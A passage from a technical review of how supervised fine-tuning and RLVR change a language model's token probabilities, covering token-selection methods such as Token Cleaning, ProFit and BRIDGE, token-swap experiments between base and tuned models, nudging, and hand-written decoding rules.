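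Because of these effects, a token's gradient is an imperfect guide to how much its probability will change. A token with almost no gradient can still shift when the model is trained on similar contexts. The matrix $A$ partly limits these shifts where the model is nearly certain, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, but a probability of 0.5 can move considerably. Spillover also helps explain why Chatterjee and colleagues could change their models' responses by training on prompts alone.

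*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same decomposition to only the first response token, which avoids the sum over positions. If a harmless prompt is similar to a harmful one, as measured by $K$, training the model to refuse the harmful one should also make "I cannot" more likely after the harmless one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the method to GRPO, where the effective learning rate varies by token and the training responses change at every iteration.

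### Noise and conflicts

A token can be improbable because it carries something the model should learn, or because the example contains a mistake or an arbitrary choice. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SFT loss treats these cases alike. For example, a useful new term and a typing error that each have a probability of 0.01 both produce a gradient of 0.99 on the target logit.

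*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates improbable tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction. When entropy is low, the model confidently predicted something else, which the paper terms a confident conflict. In its example, the label is "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Such a label may be correct, so conflicts can be about wording as well as facts.

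They found a prominent cluster of these conflicts in SFT data, but not in text the model wrote itself. They then fine-tuned three assistants on 19,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. For one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average on three general benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 76.5. In a pilot experiment, they excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy, and this nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities.

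The experiment supports their view that conflicts cause much of the damage, but their explanation is incomplete. They say that conflicts produce very large gradients and that uncertain predictions produce smaller ones. However, for a target token with probability 0.01, the logit gradient has length 1.40 if one other token has the remaining 0.99, and about 1.00 if 99 other tokens share it equally. This 40 percent difference seems too small to explain the result. Conflicts may also do more damage because fitting them overturns confident predictions that may have been right, and because their gradients stay large for longer. A target that starts at a probability of one in a million keeps a gradient near 1 for many more steps than one that starts at 0.01.

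### Familiar and unfamiliar training responses

The gradient calculation implies that the number of tokens SFT changes depends on the training data. If the training responses are close to what the base model would write, few positions give a consistent gradient, and SFT should change few tokens. If they are in a style that the base model does not pick up from the opening, positions throughout the response give a gradient, and SFT should change many tokens.

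Training on unknown facts should also cause broad change, but for a different reason. A response may contain only one token the base model could not have predicted, such as the name of a city, so most of the gradient from that response comes from that token. But a thousand unrelated facts, unlike a repeated greeting, share no pattern for the model to learn. Fitting them changes weights that the model also uses to recall other facts, so its answers to questions outside the training set can change too.

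The evidence on style is mostly indirect. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) finds that a model's own responses contain fewer improbable tokens than those from other sources, and links this to smaller drops in performance on tasks outside the training data. Diao and colleagues found the same contrast between a model's own text and SFT data. Both results concern how well models retain their abilities rather than how many response tokens change.

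The token counts for SFT on long reasoning traces and on ordinary chat fit the prediction. But Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA results show that the training method can keep the change small even when the responses come from another model.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested familiarity with facts more directly. They sorted questions about places into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, then fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They measured the KL divergence between Llama 3 8B and its tuned versions on questions the base model already answered reliably.

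As the training set grew beyond 240 examples, divergence rose most in the models trained on facts the base model rarely or never got right. Accuracy on the reliably known questions fell too. After training on 1,920 examples, accuracy was 83.5 percent for the model trained on unknown facts and 93.2 percent for the model trained on well-known ones.

The prediction implies this if learning unknown facts disturbs known ones. However, divergence was higher after 60 examples than after 240, which does not fit. Ye and colleagues attribute this to unstable training on so little data, which amounted to about eight updates.

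They measured divergence only at the first answer token and only over the tuned model's ten highest-scoring candidates. They did this to exclude words such as "the" and "a", which the base model rates as likely and the tuned models had learned to skip. The result therefore shows that the change spread to other questions, but not how many tokens would change in a longer response.

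## Which training tokens have the most influence

The training tokens that cause a change in a model's output may differ from the output tokens that change. A training token's influence is how much training on it changes the model's loss or behaviour elsewhere. A token with a large gradient may have little influence. For example, a typing error can produce a large gradient, but learning to reproduce it may not help with anything else.

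The most direct way to measure a token's influence would be to fine-tune the model twice, once with the token in the loss and once without it, and compare the results. Doing this for every token in a dataset with ten million response tokens would require ten million extra training runs, and the effect of one token would usually be smaller than the random variation between runs. Researchers therefore estimate each token's influence, then test the estimates by training on the tokens with the highest estimated influence.

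### Loss differences

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, start from the idea that much of a good response is common phrasing that the base model already knows. They fine-tune the base model on part of the data and check which tokens in the rest have become easier to predict. If $\theta$ is the base model and $\theta'$ is the tuned copy (the reference model), the score of token $y$ in context $c$ is

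$$\text{Score}(y)=\ell(y\mid c;\theta)-\ell(y\mid c;\theta')=\ln\frac{p_{\theta'}(y\mid c)}{p_{\theta}(y\mid c)}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at that token. Suppose the base model gives a closing marker a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.60. The loss falls from 3.91 to 0.51, so the score is 3.40. A word that goes from 0.98 to 0.99 scores 0.01. A typing error with a probability of 0.001 under both models has a loss of 6.9 but scores 0, because the tuning did nothing to make it predictable.

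Pang and colleagues rank all response tokens in the dataset by this score and compute the loss on only the top 60 percent. In a second version, they split the data into five parts and fine-tune on all response tokens in the first. They use the resulting model to choose tokens in the second part, fine-tune on those, and repeat for the remaining parts, using each new model as the reference for the next.

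Strictly, the score measures how other data affected the token, while influence is the token's effect on other data. The two are equal for one small training step. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss on the reference model's training data, a step of size $\eta$ against $G$ lowers the token's loss $\ell$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell\cdot G$. A step of the same size on the token alone lowers the loss on that data by the same amount. Training a reference model takes many steps, so the two are only approximately equal in practice.

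The choice of reference model can strongly affect the final model, and a stronger model is not always a better reference. Pang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which beats their own reference model by 11 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The final model's MMLU score hardly changed (56.96 against 57.09), but its score on TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages on which the Instruct model does badly, fell from 52.60 to 39.17.

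Their theory weighs the benefit of cleaner data against the cost of having less of it. Of $M$ tokens, suppose a share $r$ survives the selection. Their upper bound on the error improves, with high probability, if selection lowers the share of wrongly labelled tokens (useful ones masked or useless ones kept) by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt r}-1\right)$$

where $\delta$ sets the confidence level. For ten million tokens, $r=0.6$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.0003, so even a tiny improvement in the labels would justify discarding 40 percent of the tokens. But the bound treats tokens as independent draws, which neighbouring words in a response are not. It probably understates the cost of discarding data.

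### Gradient alignment

Another approach is to choose a target, such as the loss $J$ on held-out examples of a task, and calculate how one small step on training token $t$ would change it:

$$J(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_t)\approx J(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t\cdot\nabla J$$

A training token's score is the dot product $\nabla\ell_t\cdot\nabla J$ of its loss gradient and the target loss's gradient. In an invented model with two weights, a token with gradient $(-0.8,\,0.3)$ and a target with gradient $(-0.5,\,-0.2)$ give a score of $0.40-0.06=0.34$, so a training step of size 0.01 on that token lowers the target loss by about 0.0034. A second token with gradient $(0.9,\,0.1)$ scores −0.47, so training on it raises the target loss, even though its gradient is about the same size as the first token's.

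*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) scores each token against both the new task and the abilities the model already has. Developers rarely have the pretraining data needed to measure the effect on existing abilities, so the method instead uses a penalty for moving weights away from their original values. The penalty is heavier for weights that strongly affect the original model's predictions.

AlphaToken also separates a token's direct effect from its effect on later predictions:

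$$\nabla\ell_t^{\text{total}}=\nabla\ell_t+\sum_{k>t}\nabla\ell_{t\to k}$$

The first term comes from predicting the token itself. The sum comes from the token's use as context, because the loss at each later token $k$ also passes gradient back through position $t$. The method estimates the sum from how strongly later positions attend to position $t$.

AlphaToken's score counts both a token's direct effect, through its own loss, and its indirect effect, through the losses of later tokens. Including the indirect effect is reasonable for measuring influence but less so for deciding which tokens to mask. AlphaToken takes low-scoring tokens out of the loss, which removes only their direct effect. They stay in the context, so later losses still pass gradient through them.

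Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, use influence functions to find the tokens that make a model toxic, mostly in pretraining data. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij}=-(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij})$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic completions, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ is the same average for harmless ones, and $\nabla L(x_{ij})$ is the gradient of the token's loss. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which lets the formula estimate where the weights would settle after training instead of after a single step. Subtracting $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ is necessary because documents with high scores were otherwise full of punctuation and words like "the", which have little to do with toxicity.

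Scoring whole documents worked poorly, since removing the highest-scoring half of the training examples cut toxicity by about a third but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then selected at most 2 percent of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and trained the model to make them less probable. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 56.0 to 5.4 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. A small share of tokens can therefore have a large effect when the model is trained to make them less probable, though leaving the same tokens out of the loss would probably have a smaller effect.

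### What happens when many tokens change together

*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of a response token depends on what else the example contains. For example, training on "x² = 9" makes sense if the prompt still contains "x = 3". The paper's method, BRIDGE, removes a quarter of the tokens in each prompt and masks a quarter of those in each response. In each of four rounds, it scores the response tokens by gradient alignment, chooses the prompt tokens that best support them, and rescores the response tokens given the shortened prompt.

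Wu and colleagues tested whether single-token effects add up by first measuring some of them exactly, as finite differences. They replaced one prompt token with another, recomputed the gradient at each response token and recorded how much its score changed. They then replaced several prompt tokens at once and compared the joint change with the sum of the single changes, on 200 mathematics examples.

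| | 2 tokens replaced | 32 tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of joint change and sum | 0.906 | 0.525 |
| Rank correlation | 0.795 | 0.481 |
| Overlap among the top quarter of response tokens | 82% | 60% |

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the sum predicts the joint change perfectly, except for its overall size. The similarity probably falls partly because of redundancy. If a prompt states a fact twice, replacing either mention changes little, but replacing both removes the fact. The sum still identifies many of the most affected response tokens, with more overlap than the 25 percent expected by chance.

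These figures apply to changes in the prompt, not to masking response tokens. For fixed weights, the gradient of the whole response is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the tokens' scores add exactly. The difficulty is that the scores change as training updates the weights.

Wu and colleagues ranked the response tokens of about 36,000 examples using three versions of Llama-3.2-3B: the base model, a copy fine-tuned on about 5 percent of the data, and a copy fine-tuned on 10 percent. The rank correlation was −0.14 between the base model and the 5 percent copy, and 0.05 between the two copies. Yet training on the tokens chosen by either copy gave almost the same accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems (15.96 and 16.06 percent), compared with 13.96 percent for tokens chosen by the base model.

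The two copies agreed better on the top 5 percent of tokens, so a small core of tokens may have most of the influence. Many different selections may also be about equally good. Either way, one token's score at one checkpoint is weak evidence of how much that token matters over a whole training run.

### Choosing tokens well or just using fewer

A method that trains on selected tokens may outperform ordinary SFT because it chose good tokens, or because training on any smaller set of tokens does less damage. Telling these explanations apart requires a control that drops the same number of tokens at random.

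Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca. The table below shows its results on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. RHO-1 is an earlier loss-difference method developed for pretraining, and LLMLingua-2 is a tool for shortening prompts. The selection methods kept about the same total number of tokens.

| Training | Tokens cut from | Four-benchmark average | IFEval, whole prompts | IFEval, single instructions |
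|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | 45.57 | 7.39 | 12.58 |
| full SFT | nothing | 39.90 | 27.35 | 41.96 |
| random selection | prompt and response | 44.68 | 25.94 | 38.43 |
| LLMLingua-2 | prompt | 45.86 | 27.15 | 39.75 |
| RHO-1 | response | 45.91 | 27.26 | 39.89 |
| BRIDGE | prompt and response | 46.76 | 28.67 | 41.30 |

BRIDGE beats full SFT by 6.86 points on the four-benchmark average, and random selection beats it by 4.78, so about 70 percent of the gain doesn't require choosing tokens carefully. Random selection does worsen instruction following, especially on single instructions. BRIDGE roughly matches full SFT on instruction following, with differences that are small compared with the variation across training runs.

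Training on fewer tokens does not fully explain that 70 percent, however. Most of the damage from full SFT is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 28.28 to 12.13 percent, compared with 28.00 percent under random selection. It would be surprising if removing a quarter of the tokens were enough to prevent almost all of that loss. LLMLingua-2 also prevented it while training on every response token, and RHO-1 did so with the prompts intact. The reported results do not explain why such different cuts have the same effect.

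Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using SFT on mathematics. They gave every variant the same shortened prompts and the same limit on response tokens, and varied only which response tokens counted in the loss.

| Response tokens in the loss | MATH | Average on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| all, with full prompts (full SFT) | 16.66 | 40.76 |
| random tokens | 11.48 | 46.08 |
| highest-scoring tokens | 15.20 | 46.53 |
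| highest-scoring expressions and steps, always with the final answer | 15.96 | 46.92 |

The random cut preserved the model's other abilities almost as well as the best selection but lost about five points on MATH. Choosing by score recovered most of those points. In this experiment, almost any selection limited the loss of other abilities, and good selection mainly helped the model learn the new task. Each variant was run only once, but 3.7 points on MATH is large compared with BRIDGE's spread of about half a point across runs.

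Pang and colleagues also ran a random control, and in their experiments cutting tokens at random gave no benefit. The next table splits the change in average benchmark score into steps. For Pang and colleagues, the chosen tokens are those from the version with one fixed reference model. The two studies use different benchmarks, so only the pattern is comparable.

| Study | Base model | Full SFT against base model | Random cut against full SFT | Chosen tokens against random cut |
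|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-3.2-3B | −5.67 | +4.78 | +2.08 |
| Wu and colleagues, Alpaca | Gemma-3-4B | −6.03 | +4.73 | +2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues, Alpaca | Qwen3.5-9B | +1.72 | −0.78 | +2.32 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | +5.68 | −0.44 | +2.55 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +6.33 | −0.13 | +2.33 |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | +1.24 | −0.48 | +1.56 |

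Removing training tokens at random helped a lot where full SFT had harmed the model and hurt slightly where it had not. Selecting the tokens added 1.6 to 2.6 points over random removal in every case, so selection probably has a real but modest effect.

Some of that effect may have causes other than the choice of response tokens. BRIDGE also chooses which prompt tokens to keep. For Qwen, Wu and colleagues trained the random control at half of BRIDGE's learning rate and for two passes instead of three. Pang and colleagues rank tokens across the whole dataset, so their method can discard entire examples. They also tested RHO, which keeps the same share of every example. On Mistral-7B, RHO averaged 53.60, against 53.64 for random tokens, so the benefit of their own method on that model may have come from dropping poor examples.

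Selection doesn't save computing time either. On Llama-3.2-3B, scoring and training with BRIDGE took 3.59 GPU-hours in total, compared with 2.29 for full SFT.

### Improbable tokens

*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks every training token whose current probability is below a threshold such as 0.1. This seems to be the opposite of a loss-difference method, which favours tokens that the base model predicted badly.

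ProFit is based on the idea that a training response is only one of many acceptable answers, and that its improbable tokens are mostly wording the writer could have replaced. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to label tokens as either essential to the reasoning or interchangeable, and computed their probabilities under Qwen3-4B-Base. Most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable. Improbable tokens also have the largest gradients, so Liu and colleagues argue that the interchangeable tokens outweigh the essential ones in training.

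The ProFit paper reports results for several base models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score over five reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks was 41.39 with ordinary SFT and 52.33 with ProFit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were much closer, at 26.70 and 27.04. More than half of the Qwen gain comes from GSM8K, where accuracy was 82.50 percent before fine-tuning, 55.43 percent after ordinary SFT, and 87.55 percent after ProFit.

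ProFit's main comparisons do not include a random mask of the same size, although Wu and colleagues show that masking tokens at random can prevent much of this kind of damage. Liu and colleagues tried the reverse mask, training only on improbable tokens, and it did worse than ordinary SFT at every threshold. This suggests that the kind of token matters, although the reverse mask probably also leaves far fewer tokens to learn from.

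The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, as four invented tokens show.

| Token | Probability, base → reference | Loss difference | Top 60% by loss difference | ProFit, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing marker | 0.02 → 0.60 | 3.40 | probably kept | masked at first |
| likely word | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.56 | probably kept | kept |
| nearly certain word | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.01 | probably masked | kept |
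| typing error | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0 | probably masked | masked |

Both methods would train on the likely word and ignore the typing error. They differ on the nearly certain word, but its gradient is so small that including it hardly affects training. The difference matters more for tokens like the closing marker, which are improbable at first but easy to learn. Even this difference may be temporary, because ProFit checks the probability again at every training step and adds the marker to the loss if training on other tokens lifts it above the threshold.

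Whether a model should learn such tokens probably depends on what it lacks. Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve most GSM8K problems, so training it on unfamiliar wording could do little good there and a lot of harm. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's TydiQA score rose from 21.10 to 49.60 after full SFT, so that model clearly had something to learn, and many of the tokens it learned from were presumably improbable at the start.

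Liu and colleagues limit their claim to mathematics and other tasks that depend on logic, and note that improbable tokens may add variety to creative writing. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly as they raised the threshold, though it stayed above that of ordinary SFT. They suggest that the mask was removing rare technical names. These names are improbable because few texts contain them, but other words cannot replace them.

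## Whether the changed tokens account for the change in behaviour

The number of changed tokens does not show whether those tokens cause the tuned model's new behaviour. Suppose a solution contains 100 calculation steps, and tuning raises the probability of the correct token at each step from 0.98 to 0.995. The base model already ranks the correct token first at every step, and the JS divergence is only about 0.002 nats, so none of these positions would count as changed. Yet the chance of sampling all 100 steps correctly rises from 13 to 61 percent. If the two models also disagree on 40 words of phrasing, a count of changed tokens will include those 40 words but none of the calculation steps that caused the improvement.

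A token-swap test, in which one model writes the response and the other supplies the token at selected positions, can reveal the mistake. In this example, putting the tuned model's 40 words into the base model's text would leave the chance of a correct solution at 13 percent. If the chance rose to 61 percent instead, the 40 words would be enough to produce the improvement.

### Swapping tokens between a base model and its tuned version

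In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues ran this test on models trained with RLVR. Let $a$ be the next-token distribution of the model that writes the response and $b$ that of the other model. At each position the program computes both and draws the next token by the rule

$$x_t\sim\begin{cases}b(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } D_{\text{JS}}(a,b)>\varepsilon\\ a(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

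The swapped token becomes part of the context, and the first model continues from there. The researchers can also cap the number of swaps, after which the first model generates the rest of the response without swaps. Raising the cap step by step shows how accuracy changes with the number of swaps.

Tokens can be swapped in either direction. Inserting the tuned model's tokens while the base model writes a response shows whether those tokens are enough to match the tuned model's behaviour. When the tuned model writes instead, replacing some of its tokens with the base model's shows whether its behaviour depends on its own choices at those positions.

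Meng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B and its two RLVR versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, and averaged accuracy over 32 responses to each competition problem. The token counts below are averages per response.

| Tuned model and problems | Direction | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | insert tuned tokens | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% → over 25% |
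| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | revert to base tokens | 29 | 5% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | insert tuned tokens | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | revert to base tokens | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | insert tuned tokens | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | insert tuned tokens | 230 | 6.47% | 5% → over 33% |

Inserting a few percent of tokens was therefore enough to bring the base model up to the tuned model's accuracy. DAPO needed many more swaps than SimpleRL, partly because its responses were longer (roughly 3,600 tokens versus 1,000, calculated from the reported shares). Accuracy rose steadily as swaps accumulated, so no single token accounts for the gain. On AIME 2025 the mixture scored above SimpleRL's 12.7 percent, but the difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

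The counts exclude swaps where the other model picked the same token. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, divergence crossed the threshold about 75 times per response, and the token changed in 38 of these cases. Seventy-five crossings in 1,000 tokens is more than one might expect, since over 98 percent of positions in SimpleRL's own responses had near-zero divergence. This is probably because the base model wrote most of the text here, and the two models disagree more often on text it wrote. The number of swaps a base model needs therefore differs from the number of changed tokens in the tuned model's responses.

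The reversion results are harder to interpret. The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible words that a human reader would often consider interchangeable with the originals, so nonsense tokens did not cause the collapse. But one wrong step can make a solution fail, so replacing 29 of the tuned model's tokens with a weaker model's could erase its advantage even if training had also improved it in many other places. The results show that the tuned model can't recover from these substitutions, but not that its whole advantage lies in the replaced tokens.

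As a control, Meng and colleagues inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose much more slowly. This confirms that position matters, but the control is weak because the two models nearly agree at most positions. A random swap therefore usually leaves the token unchanged, yet still counts as a swap. A stricter control would insert DAPO's tokens only where they differ from the base model's choice and divergence is below the threshold.

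The sampling method also reduces the effect of small probability changes. All these responses used top-p at 0.7, which excludes the least likely tokens. With this setting, both models in the opening example would get all 100 calculation steps right, and the improvement from 13 to 61 percent would disappear. The swapped tokens account for nearly all of the gain at this setting, but small changes at many positions could matter more when a model samples from its full distribution.

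These tests cover only RLVR. Meng and colleagues also had an SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B but did not run swaps on it. That model had more high-divergence positions than DAPO, so it would probably need more swaps. The RLVR results don't show whether inserting its tokens would reproduce its behaviour.

### How much a few tokens can carry

The base model relies on the tuned model more than 38 times, because the program has to run the tuned model at every position to find where the two diverge. The tuned model helps determine both where to intervene and what to write, and a base model alone provides neither piece of information.

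Inserted tokens can also contain part of the solution. A token could easily name the right method or correct a wrong number. Word choice could also encode the answer itself. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten choices between two plausible words are enough to specify it, and thirty-eight could distinguish about 275 billion cases. There is no sign that RLVR models encode answers this way.

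The base model could have written most of the inserted tokens itself, and sometimes would have. At high-divergence positions, the tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's three most likely more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. But choosing between two plausible approaches is often the hardest part of a competition problem, so a model that learns to choose the right one reliably has improved in an important way, even if it could already carry out both.

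### A bound on the remaining difference

Meng and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mixture can differ from the model that supplies the swapped tokens. Let $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_b$ be their distributions over whole responses, and let $N_0$ be the number of positions the rule leaves alone. If the rule uses a KL threshold $\varepsilon$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_b)\le\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

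The proof adds up the KL at each position by the chain rule. At a swapped position the mixture uses the other model's distribution, so the KL there is zero. At every other position it is at most $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the rule would have made a swap.

This bound is too loose to explain the results. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 1,000 untouched positions, it allows a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in accuracy between two models to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between their responses. For 10 nats, this limit is 2.2, or 220 percentage points, but two accuracies can never differ by more than 100 points. To guarantee that the accuracies are within 5 points of each other, $D$ would have to be at most 0.005 nats, or 0.000005 nats per position.

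The actual divergence is the average KL at the untouched positions multiplied by their number, and Meng and colleagues point out that this average is typically far below the threshold. But even an average of 0.0001 nats would add up to 0.1 nats over 1,000 positions and allow a gap of 22 points. The bound also holds only if swaps continue to the end of the response, so it does not cover the experiments with a cap. Those experiments also used a JS threshold, and the corresponding proof needs a differently weighted version of JS. The evidence that a few tokens are enough is therefore the measured accuracy, and the bound adds little.

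### Nudging a base model with a smaller tuned model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) provides evidence closer to ordinary instruction tuning. A large base model writes the response, but when the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller tuned model supplies one word. Unlike the swap rule above, this method needs only the base model to decide where to intervene.

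It works because base models tend to be uncertain where tuning changes the token. Fei and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version on school mathematics problems. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90 percent of the time. Flagging every position where that probability was below 0.5 would catch over 80 percent of the shifted positions while flagging only 11 percent of all positions.

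The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbol puzzles and general knowledge.

| Large base model | Small tuned model | Base alone | Small tuned alone | Base with nudging | Large tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | OLMo 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

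The small model usually produced about 10 percent of the tokens. On open-ended requests, its share was 5.5 percent for Gemma, 15.7 percent for Llama and 17.9 percent for OLMo. Most of these tokens were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "Here" or the number that starts a list.

Without nudging, the base models' scores understate their ability. Gemma 2 27B scored 17.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Much of the gain from nudging could come just from getting the model to answer the question.

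The nudged base Llama model's small lead over Llama 2-Chat 70B also depends on a single puzzle, in which several people each flip a coin or leave it alone and the model must work out which side ends up on top. Large tuned models tend to reply that the chance is 50 percent. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 38.3 on it, and the nudged base model scored 57.4. Without this puzzle, the chat model would be slightly ahead, at 58.6 to 57.9.

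Varying the sizes of the two models gives more convincing evidence. In tests with Gemma 2 on three benchmarks, a larger base model helped a lot, but a larger nudging model helped very little. If the inserted words contained much of the solution, a larger nudging model should have helped more. The result suggests that the words mainly steer the base model towards abilities it already has.

The small model may still supply some answers. Whenever it intervenes, it drafts the next 16 tokens. If the draft ends the response, the program adds all of it and stops. The last few words of a solution often contain the final answer, so the small model sometimes writes that answer, although it has the base model's working in its context.

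Nudging worked much less well with Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter base model, nudged by the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, scored 68.5 on GSM8K, while the small tuned model alone scored 73.3. The combination also scored lower than the small model on many other benchmarks, though not on MMLU. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's post-training, which deliberately strengthened mathematics, coding and reasoning. If tuning has added such skills, inserting a few words where the base model is uncertain does not transfer them. Most current assistants also receive extensive training of this kind, so Llama 3 is probably a better guide to them than Llama 2.

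Inserting a word can also make a response worse. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, the Llama 2 base model began with "You are a young, yummy, yogic". With nudging, it wrote a polite introduction and then "You are a helpful assistant", a line from its prompt.

Nudging does not isolate SFT either, because RLHF also shaped the words that Llama 2-Chat inserted.

### Replacing the tuned model with three rules

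Even if fine-tuning changes only a few tokens, it may be hard to know which ones to change. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but finding and correcting the other 5 percent could require most of what makes the strong program good. They therefore tested whether very simple changes are enough to make a base model follow instructions.

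They wrote a function $r$ by hand that gives every token $w$ a score in context $x$, and combined it with the base model:

$$p(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;e^{r(w,x)}$$

A score of +4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55 if the other tokens have a score of zero. The function has three rules:

- The score of the closing marker rises steadily with the length of the response.
- Every token that has already appeared in the response gets a penalty.
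- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change in score at every position. For example, the rule sharply lowers the left angle bracket, which base models copy from the chat template.

The third rule also lowers the probability of "I", "We" and "Should", because base models often began needless refusals with these words. Safety training does the opposite. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, "I" was among the tokens whose probability it raised most.

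Hewitt and colleagues applied the rules to Llama 2 7B and compared its responses with those of the same model after SFT on LIMA's examples. A language model judged which response was better, with a correction for length. A score of 50 percent would mean the two sets of responses were equally good.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Wins against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| base model | 2.4% |
| base model with all three rules | 24.4% |
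| without the rule on ending | 10.4% |
| without the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |
| without the 15 token changes | 16.3% |

The main doubt about token swaps and nudging is that they may pass on the answer to a question. The rules can't do this, because they contain no facts and don't use a tuned model's predictions. Their effect is therefore good evidence that part of instruction following needs only crude changes to token probabilities, and that much of a base model's failure comes from repeating itself and not stopping.

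But the rules recover only part of the effect of SFT. The responses lost about three comparisons in four, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three examples they print is a good answer. When asked how the US states got their names, the model instead described the country and its first European settlers. The researchers also adjusted the rules by hand after seeing how the base model failed, so the rules contain some human knowledge. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included examples of instructions and answers, which would have made the task easier.

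SFT on quite different material gave similar scores. Llama 2 7B won 23.7 percent of comparisons after SFT on school mathematics problems alone, and 22.9 percent after SFT on poems. Different changes can therefore make a base model follow instructions to some extent, so the success of one set does not show that ordinary instruction tuning works through the same changes.

### Reasoning models

Chat tuning may be a favourable case for the view that the changed tokens account for the change in behaviour, because a base model can often continue in a helpful style once the response has begun. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* that this does not hold for a reasoning model. They compared the top-ranked tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained by SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, with those of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one base and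 one chat.

For the reasoning model, the share of positions where the first choices differed dropped to about 20 percent early in the response, then rose to about 30 percent and stayed there. By contrast, disagreement between the chat model and the base model fell and stayed low. The reasoning model's disagreement was highest at the start of sentences, where it often wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". It fell from about 40 percent there to about 15 percent after the first several tokens.

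The difference in size does not explain this pattern. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed much more closely with the 32-billion-parameter model throughout the response, even though the size gap was the same. Training on similar reasoning text therefore seems to matter more than size for how often the models agree.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, because the models' token predictions still differ when the context is longer. This is weak evidence, since a model that often starts sentences with "Wait" would keep differing from a base model even if the word didn't improve its reasoning. To find out whether such words help, researchers have to change them and measure the effect on accuracy.

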